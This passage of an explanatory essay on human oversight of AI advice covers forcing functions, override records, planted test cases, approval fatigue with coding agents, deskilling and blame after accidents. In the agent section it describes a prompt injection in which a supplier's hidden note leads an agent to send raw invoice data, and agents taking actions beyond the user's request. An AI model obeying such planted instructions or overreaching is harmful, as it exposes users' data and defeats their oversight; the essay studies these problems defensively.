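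Recording a verdict before seeing the software's warnings also takes time. The radiologist has to study the scan either way, so a conscientious reader loses only the seconds needed to record the verdict. A reader who had been glancing at the boxes and moving on loses much more, but only because she now has to do work the hospital assumed she was already doing. In an emergency, even a short delay in seeing a correct warning might matter more than an independent opinion.

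### Making people think before they accept

Recording a judgment first is what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think. Doctors have used such measures for years, for example by pausing before a diagnosis or explicitly ruling out an alternative.

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with simpler ones in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions and explanations. The forcing designs required participants to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The simpler designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's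 confidence.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Simpler designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to engage made them follow fewer wrong AI suggestions, but they still followed almost half of them. On the questions where the AI was wrong, they remained far less accurate than people who had no AI.

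Forcing did not improve overall results, probably because people also ignored more good advice. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with the simpler designs and 67% with the forcing designs. At those rates, and if all mistakes matter equally, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is very rough because it comes from rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing is a poor choice for a highly accurate system unless accepting its errors does much more harm than rejecting its good advice.

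The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so recording a first decision was not clearly better than a 30-second wait. However, the experiment may have been too small to show a modest advantage.

The evidence that users dislike the designs that help them most is weaker than Buçinca and colleagues' summary suggests, although their study is often cited for showing this. Participants rated how willing they were to use each system frequently, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the simpler ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they preferred them to working without AI, which scored 3.13.

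The claim of unpopularity depends mainly on a correlation. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Comfortable designs may make people careless, but people who notice a system's mistakes also have good reason to like it less.

The benefits also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with both high and low need for cognition find the right ingredient, but only those with high need for cognition became significantly better at the complete task of finding it and choosing the best replacement. An organisation might therefore see the least improvement among the staff who most needed prompting to think.

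More recent work suggests the type of thinking matters as well as the amount. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with a language model, which first produced a plan of its steps. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both.

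Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Combining the two exercises brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful. This is some evidence that a forcing function can work without being burdensome, and a reason not to choose one by asking users which they prefer. However, questions about assumptions may suit plans better than scans, because a box around a spot on a scan has no steps to inspect, as a plan does.

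### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Cognitive forcing adds effort before a person accepts advice. Many ordinary screens instead make advice harder to reject than to accept, because accepting takes one click while rejecting means entering a correction or justifying the decision.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this imbalance on 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which had wrong figures.

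People who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but also more of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but an analysis that allowed for differences between participants found no change.

Beck and colleagues emphasise that the extra step reduced engagement and led people to accept errors. But people also did better on correct figures, which suggests a second effect. Someone who suspects a figure and has to supply a better one must go back to the table, and may find that the original was right. The requirement may therefore have discouraged some people from rejecting anything while making others check their doubts, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

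Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on which mistakes matter more. In a hospital whose software draws mostly correct boxes, rejecting fewer correct boxes could improve overall accuracy even if doctors accepted more false ones. The step would still be a bad choice if each accepted false box led to surgery, but a good one if a second doctor reviewed every accepted box and nobody rechecked the rejected ones.

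Effort was also not the main reason people missed errors. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Making a figure easier to reject does little to help people who cannot tell it is wrong.

Other results from the experiment are harder to apply elsewhere. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, but more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them. The same people also rejected more correct figures, so they might have done worse with a reliable system. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect, unlike the payments in the maze study. The most likely explanation is that participants in the maze study were sure to be paid for each correct answer, while most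 people checking emissions had little chance of winning the bonus.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether a suggestion is correct and another enter any correction. Rejecting a suggestion then takes the first person no more effort than accepting it. They also ask whether radiologists and loan officers would respond to extra work as the study's participants did. Professionals have more at stake and more knowledge, but they also have many more cases to get through.

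### A scan screen redesigned

Suppose the radiologist's current screen shows the boxes as soon as a scan opens, along with a notice that the software is 90% accurate. Each box comes with a paragraph of reasons. She can accept a box with one click, but she must write a justification to reject it.

In the redesign, the scan opens without the software's boxes. She marks anything suspicious, chooses "clear", "suspicious" or "unsure", and only then sees the software's findings. If recording a verdict takes ten seconds, 300 scans take an extra 50 minutes. She may also stick with a wrong first verdict when the software is right. The hospital could keep the old order for emergencies, but it would then lose her independent judgment in the cases where mistakes may be most serious.

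The interface has to offer the "unsure" button before it shows the advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice are less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong. In one experiment with more than 850 people, raising the stakes made those who had AI advice say "I don't know" about 6 percentage points more often and answer about 7 points more accurately. Somebody has to deal with the uncertain scans, however, and a department without a spare colleague may quietly discourage use of the button.

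A confidence level for each box replaces the notice about overall accuracy. The hospital sets these levels by comparing the software's past findings with confirmed diagnoses, because the software's raw scores may be misleading. Suppose that of every 1,000 boxes, 900 have high confidence and 2% of those are wrong, while 100 have low confidence and 30% of those are wrong. The display directs her attention to the low-confidence boxes, which contain 30 of the 48 errors, but makes the 18 errors in the high-confidence boxes easier to miss.

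Next to each box, the screen shows the same spot on the patient's previous scan instead of the paragraph of reasons. This makes it easy to recognise a scar that has looked the same for five years. It is the closest equivalent to the highlighted route in the maze study, although that study did not involve reading scans. The comparison doesn't help with new patients. It may also keep the attention of the person reading the scan on the places the software chose, so the full image has to stay in view.

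Accepting and rejecting a box now each take one click and a choice from a short list of reasons. A colleague can redraw an inaccurate box later. Rejecting no longer takes more work than accepting, but it also no longer makes the user look again before dismissing a correct box. Accepting takes longer than before, and she may start choosing the first reason on the list out of habit.

The last change is to ask her, "What would you expect to see if this finding were wrong?" The question appears only when her first verdict and the software's disagree, or when the software's confidence is low, which keeps it from becoming routine. Checking every case can feel pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Many went through the answers one by one and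 found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

The drawback of asking selectively is that nothing interrupts her when she and the software confidently make the same mistake. If both overlook a small tumour, the screen shows agreement and she moves on to the next patient. The hospital also cannot assume that the benefits of the changes will add up, since Ghosh and colleagues found that two forcing exercises together were no better than one. It would have to test the whole screen on scans with known diagnoses, including some that the software gets wrong, and count both the errors she catches and the good advice she rejects.

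## Records, overrides, feedback and workload

A better interface can help a radiologist read a single scan, but she is also accountable for thousands of readings over months of using the software. To answer for them, she needs the authority to reject the software's findings, enough time to examine those findings, a record of what the screen showed, and information about her patients' outcomes.

These needs overlap with four conditions for effective oversight that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed and that Faas and colleagues apply to interfaces. An overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own attention and conduct, and want to do the job properly. An "override" button meets only part of the first condition. If a head of department queries every rejection, the radiologist formally has the authority to override but may rarely use it.

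A hospital can work out in advance whether she has enough time to check each box. If she has 300 boxes in a six-hour session, she has 72 seconds for each. If a careful check takes two minutes, the hospital has in effect decided that she will skip many checks, whatever its written policy.

Feedback on outcomes is harder to arrange. Biopsy results often go to another doctor, so the hospital would have to send the radiologist a regular list of her readings with the confirmed diagnoses. Even that list would mostly cover scans she had called suspicious and include few that she had wrongly called clear.

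### A record of each decision

If a patient complains after two years, the radiologist will not remember the scan. She could also misremember it, like the airline pilots who recalled instrument readings that the simulator had never shown. Running the scan through the software again may not help, because an update could have changed the boxes it draws. The system therefore has to save the details when she reads the scan.

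| Field | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, with the software version | Which boxes were on the screen | That she noticed them all |
| Confidence shown | Whether the screen signalled doubt | That the figure was accurate, or that she considered it |
| Evidence opened | Which images and earlier scans she opened, and when | That she took them in |
| Time spent | That a reading was too short for a proper check | That a long reading was careful |
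| Decision, before and after the advice | Whether she changed her verdict after seeing the boxes | Why she changed it |
| Reason | How she justified the decision that day | That this was her real reason |
| Name | Whose login was in use | That this person made the decision, or had much influence on it |

The record is much better evidence of neglect than of care. It can show that a user never opened the previous scan, but not whether a user who opened it compared it with the current one. In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

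### Two operators with the same override rate

Managers may want to summarize thousands of records in one figure, and the easiest to calculate is how often an operator overrides the system. In the invented example below, each case has two possible answers. Operator A checks the recommendations, while operator B overrides one in twenty at random.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
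| Wrong recommendations among them | 100 | 100 |
| Recommendations overridden | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 95 |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 (2%) | 190 (9.5%) |

Accepting every recommendation would have led to 100 wrong decisions, so A removes more than half of the errors and B nearly doubles them. Both have an override rate of 5% and an agreement rate of 95%.

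Changes in these rates over time are just as ambiguous. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI systems had submitted to open-source projects during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviewing period, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Yet the median time between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code had probably just waited longer in a queue, but a manager who treated elapsed time as a sign of care would conclude that the reviewers had become more thorough.

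Yu and colleagues think habituation, the dulling effect of repetition, best explains the pattern. They point out that approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But if the AI systems' code had improved, reviewers would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The study did not measure the code's quality, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

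### Planted cases with known answers

An organisation can tell operator A from operator B if it already knows the right answer to some of their cases. Airports have long used this method to test the screeners who examine X-ray images of baggage. The machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. Screeners learn from a message within seconds whether they caught or missed the planted image. The extra practice also matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

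Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of catching the item. If one screener catches 79% of the items, the average in the covert tests, a screener with that higher score would catch about 85%.

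A fair individual score requires many tests, because some planted images are much easier than others. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of tests would raise reliability to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching 0.8 took 159 tests per screener in the first half-year but 324 in the last, and by then 82% of screeners had taken fewer than 324. Average scores had risen so high that they barely distinguished good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise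 the images.

Counting only the threats that people catch can also mislead, since a screener who raises the alarm for every bag will catch them all. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the rate at which 333 cabin baggage screeners raised the alarm on bags without a planted image ranged from 0% to 19%. For hold luggage, airports can insert pictures of whole bags, including harmless ones, and so count false alarms properly.

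A hospital would likewise need to plant both wrong and correct advice. Operator A would then override about 80% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the correct ones, while operator B would override about 5% of each. If the hospital planted wrong advice in 2% of the radiologist's 300 daily boxes, she would reach 159 such tests in 27 working days, although testing with scans might take more or fewer cases than testing with baggage. The software would also have to remove every planted case before it could affect a patient's treatment.

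The airport evidence supports this use only indirectly. The machines in the study by Buser and colleagues made no recommendations, so the scores measured how well people searched, not how well they resisted wrong advice. Planted cases also have to look real, and screeners at one airport considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Planted images cannot replace covert tests, because screeners who never encounter any other threat may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contained no planted image.

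Someone also has to use the results. In 2016, the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that some airports had not sent their planted-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited what the security agency could learn about training.

### When monitoring turns into blame

Many countries require planted images, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, and airports also use them to identify screeners who detect too few threats. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

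Penalties based on a handful of tests would often punish operators for bad luck. Suppose an operator catches 80% of wrong recommendations in the long run. On a test with 20 wrong recommendations, that operator could easily score anywhere from 13 to 19. A manager who disciplined everyone scoring below 15 would punish some careless people, but also many who were as good as their colleagues.

Decision records carry a similar risk, because they document an operator's haste in far more detail than they do the employer's staffing decisions. A record may show an investigator that the radiologist spent nine seconds on a scan without showing that two colleagues were absent. It should therefore also include the length of her queue, any deadline, and any fault in the system.

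Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that employers could take data collected to support overseers and use it to judge their performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. If the hospital rewarded long readings and frequent overrides, the radiologist could leave scans open while she did something else and reject a few harmless boxes each day.

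The pattern of mistakes can help locate the problem. If most radiologists miss the same planted error, the cause is probably the screen, the software or the workload. If one radiologist repeatedly misses errors that her colleagues catch under the same conditions, she may need training or a rest. A hospital that looks only at individual scores will tend to treat problems with the system as problems with individual radiologists.

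### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, so they reveal little about what the work is like after several weeks. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

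The researchers judged the work by five criteria from research on job design. By these criteria, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the job repetitive and isolated, and could not tell whether it achieved anything. They called it "boring" and "like a chore". One objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

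In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it was meant to improve | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Variety, autonomy and workload | One of the two most valued changes, although the work still felt repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Contact with colleagues | The other most valued change |
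| An inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback | Mastery | Helpful, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| A revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Variety and mastery | Welcome, but tutors wanted continual improvement |
| A button for saving conversations for later | Autonomy and workload | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with others |
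| Messages to students | Contact with students | Useful for correcting specific problems, but students could not reply |

Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Ratings of contact with others stayed level or fell for all but one tutor, even though tutors liked the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors more aware of how little contact the work had offered.

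Tutors continued to doubt whether their feedback mattered, with good reason. It changed the assistant only once all term, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. For most of the term, an interface could not have shown tutors any effect from their feedback.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for the assistant. Some gave contradictory feedback, and one noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and reveal disagreements about it, but that the teaching team has to decide how the assistant should behave. Likewise, if the radiologist's department has not agreed how suspicious a spot must be before a patient needs a biopsy, nobody can say which of her overrides are mistakes.

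The study is small and narrow. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, at a busy time of term, and no comparison group kept the old one. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not measure whether they found more of the assistant's errors. The study therefore does not show that bored overseers miss more errors, though that would be reasonable to expect.

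### Approving what software agents do

The tutors read conversations after they had ended and could skip most of them. People who use software agents have to make decisions in the middle of their own work, because many agents pause for permission before a step that could do harm. A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages.

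Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. However, users reject 39% of the agent's overall plans. The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe.

A planted test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

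The testers were not working on their own projects, so mistakes had little consequence for them, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The decline during sessions may also be partly due to people who approve without reading, since they get through more requests and so account for more of the later ones. But even the early figure is very low. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding human review after the check would have achieved almost nothing under these conditions.

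Repeated approval requests become less effective partly because nearly every command is harmless, so careful reading rarely reveals a problem. Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and links 105 of them to user review. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, as when it named a script without showing what the script would do.

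Users then look for ways to stop the requests. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people had chosen "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, and three read them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue. They also recommend showing whether an action is reversible and letting users specify whether they are refusing one step or a whole approach.

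More informative requests help people who read them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to put raw invoice data in the file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw data. In their experiment, 80 people each made 12 decisions using one of four designs.

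| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

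Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, with an estimated range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half the actions were unsafe, which gave participants a good reason to stay alert, and 12 decisions are too few to produce much fatigue. Reviewing 200 requests a day at 33 seconds each would take 110 minutes.

Fewer approval requests do not necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, which cut the average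 number of requests from 18 to 11. But the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions, by 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that explanation.

Another way to cut requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes cannot affect anything important. Anthropic found that this reduced requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Unlike the rules in Yan's experiment, a sandbox does not rely on the user to refuse anything, but somebody has to configure it correctly.

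### Rest, rotation and practice without the system

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a capable system gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare and difficult cases the machine cannot handle.

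Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the fall.

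Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI so that they keep their skills. They also recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes work to reduce fatigue. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present all of its changes together, so that the user can consider them carefully instead of making many hurried decisions. This suits changes that the user can undo, but not payments or file deletions, which may do harm before the review begins.

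Mitchell and colleagues would monitor attention by tracking whether reviews get shorter, overrides get rarer, or people stop requesting more information when the stakes rise. These signals have the same weaknesses as any override rate or time log, so they are better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of inattention. Planted errors give firmer evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

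Their proposal to separate roles addresses a conflict of interest that no prompt can remove. A programmer who wants to finish a task has a reason to approve whatever the agent requests. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval can more easily refuse, provided the employer does not judge the reviewer by how much work gets through. Separating the roles requires an extra salary, or at least some of a colleague's time, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

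Mitchell and colleagues combine these ideas from research in many fields but have not tested them together. Some may conflict. For example, rotation keeps people fresh, but someone who changes systems every few weeks has less time to learn how each one tends to fail.

A hospital could set aside a session each month in which the radiologist reads scans without software, using cases whose diagnoses are already known. She would get practice and prompt feedback, and a fall in her results over a year would be a warning that she was losing the skill the hospital relies on.

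## Who answers when the operator followed the system

Even with regular practice and a better screen, the radiologist will sometimes accept a wrong box, and an injured patient will want to know who is to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest the controls often takes more blame than their control over the system justifies. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

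One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Their control room had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

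Rules can put the blame on the operator even when the press does not. In US aviation, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the crew, who stalled the plane and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that the autopilot had met its standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

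Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. The accidents had become public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly right after well-publicised accidents. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common crumple zones are.

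Experimental evidence supports part of her argument. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

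In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to supervise it. The car was more automated than decision-support systems usually are, but official documents record in detail what each party did.

The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path.

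The car detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, which reduced false alarms and gave the operator a chance to take over. After that second, the car would brake at full force only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

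Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

| | What the NTSB found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, the operator | She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone | She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation |
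| Uber, the company | It had removed the second operator from its cars, rarely checked videos of operators and did too little about complacency | Arizona suspended its testing, and it settled with members of Herzberg's family, but prosecutors did not charge it |
| Uber's designers | Their software did not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it delayed emergency braking | Uber changed the software, and prosecutors charged no designer |
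| Arizona's transport department | It did not oversee the testing of automated cars sufficiently | The NTSB made recommendations to the state |

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's failings, the state's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But readers can easily take "probable cause" and "contributing factor" as a ranking of guilt.

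The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. She then returned the case for further review. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in a plea agreement, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

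Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, she had a real chance to prevent the death, and watching a video was a serious failure to do her job. But the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and notes that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems. Uber made one person's attention the last safeguard but rarely checked whether that person was paying attention. Her fault does not explain why she alone faced criminal charges. Polk gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the law or the evidence prevented charges against Uber.

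### An insurer that points to its doctors

An organisation might instead blame the tool by telling customers that a computer made the decision. In a leading American lawsuit over insurance denials, however, the patients blame the algorithm, and the insurer insists that its doctors made the decisions.

Patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth Group in Minnesota, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. The program estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, based on similar patients. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken this promise.

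UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use nH Predict to plan for patients' discharge. According to the company, these coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. It says only its physicians, currently about 122, can deny care, and that they do so without relying on the program.

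The program could influence denials even if that description is accurate. Coordinators also use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care, although they make the final choice of date. A short predicted stay could therefore bring a case to a physician sooner. Workplace targets could also have created pressure to follow the program. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of its prediction. Any coordinator working under such a target would have had to miss the target to act on a disagreement with the program.

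The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the patients documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI board oversaw the program. The company can keep the source code and underlying data private.

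The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. Its September *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts.

The judge's order on documents also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the program was the cause, because a new contractor, naviHealth, took over the reviews at the same time. The Senate's figures also cover requests made before care began, while the patients named in the lawsuit were mostly contesting decisions to end care that had already started.

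The outcome of the dispute could depend on how much a physician must do before a denial counts as the physician's decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. Medicare's rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a private plan's denial on medical grounds. The agency that runs Medicare added in 2024 that plans may use algorithms but must consider each patient's circumstances, which a physician can hardly do in a second.

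### How mock jurors judge doctors

Doctors who disagree with a system may worry about how a jury would view the disagreement. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in NEJM AI. American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for 682. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

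| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its findings are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

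The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants judged it more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it, by 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with making it while working alone, as the differences between those two conditions were small enough to be due to chance.

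Learning the AI's error rate made people much more lenient about the missed bleed. The effect was smaller in the cancer case and may have been due to chance. A hospital that keeps the software's error rates with the decision records described earlier could therefore help a radiologist defend a reasonable override.

Participants read a short description and answered without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The scan always contained an abnormality, so the study did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a box that marked an abnormality that wasn't there and sent a healthy patient for surgery.

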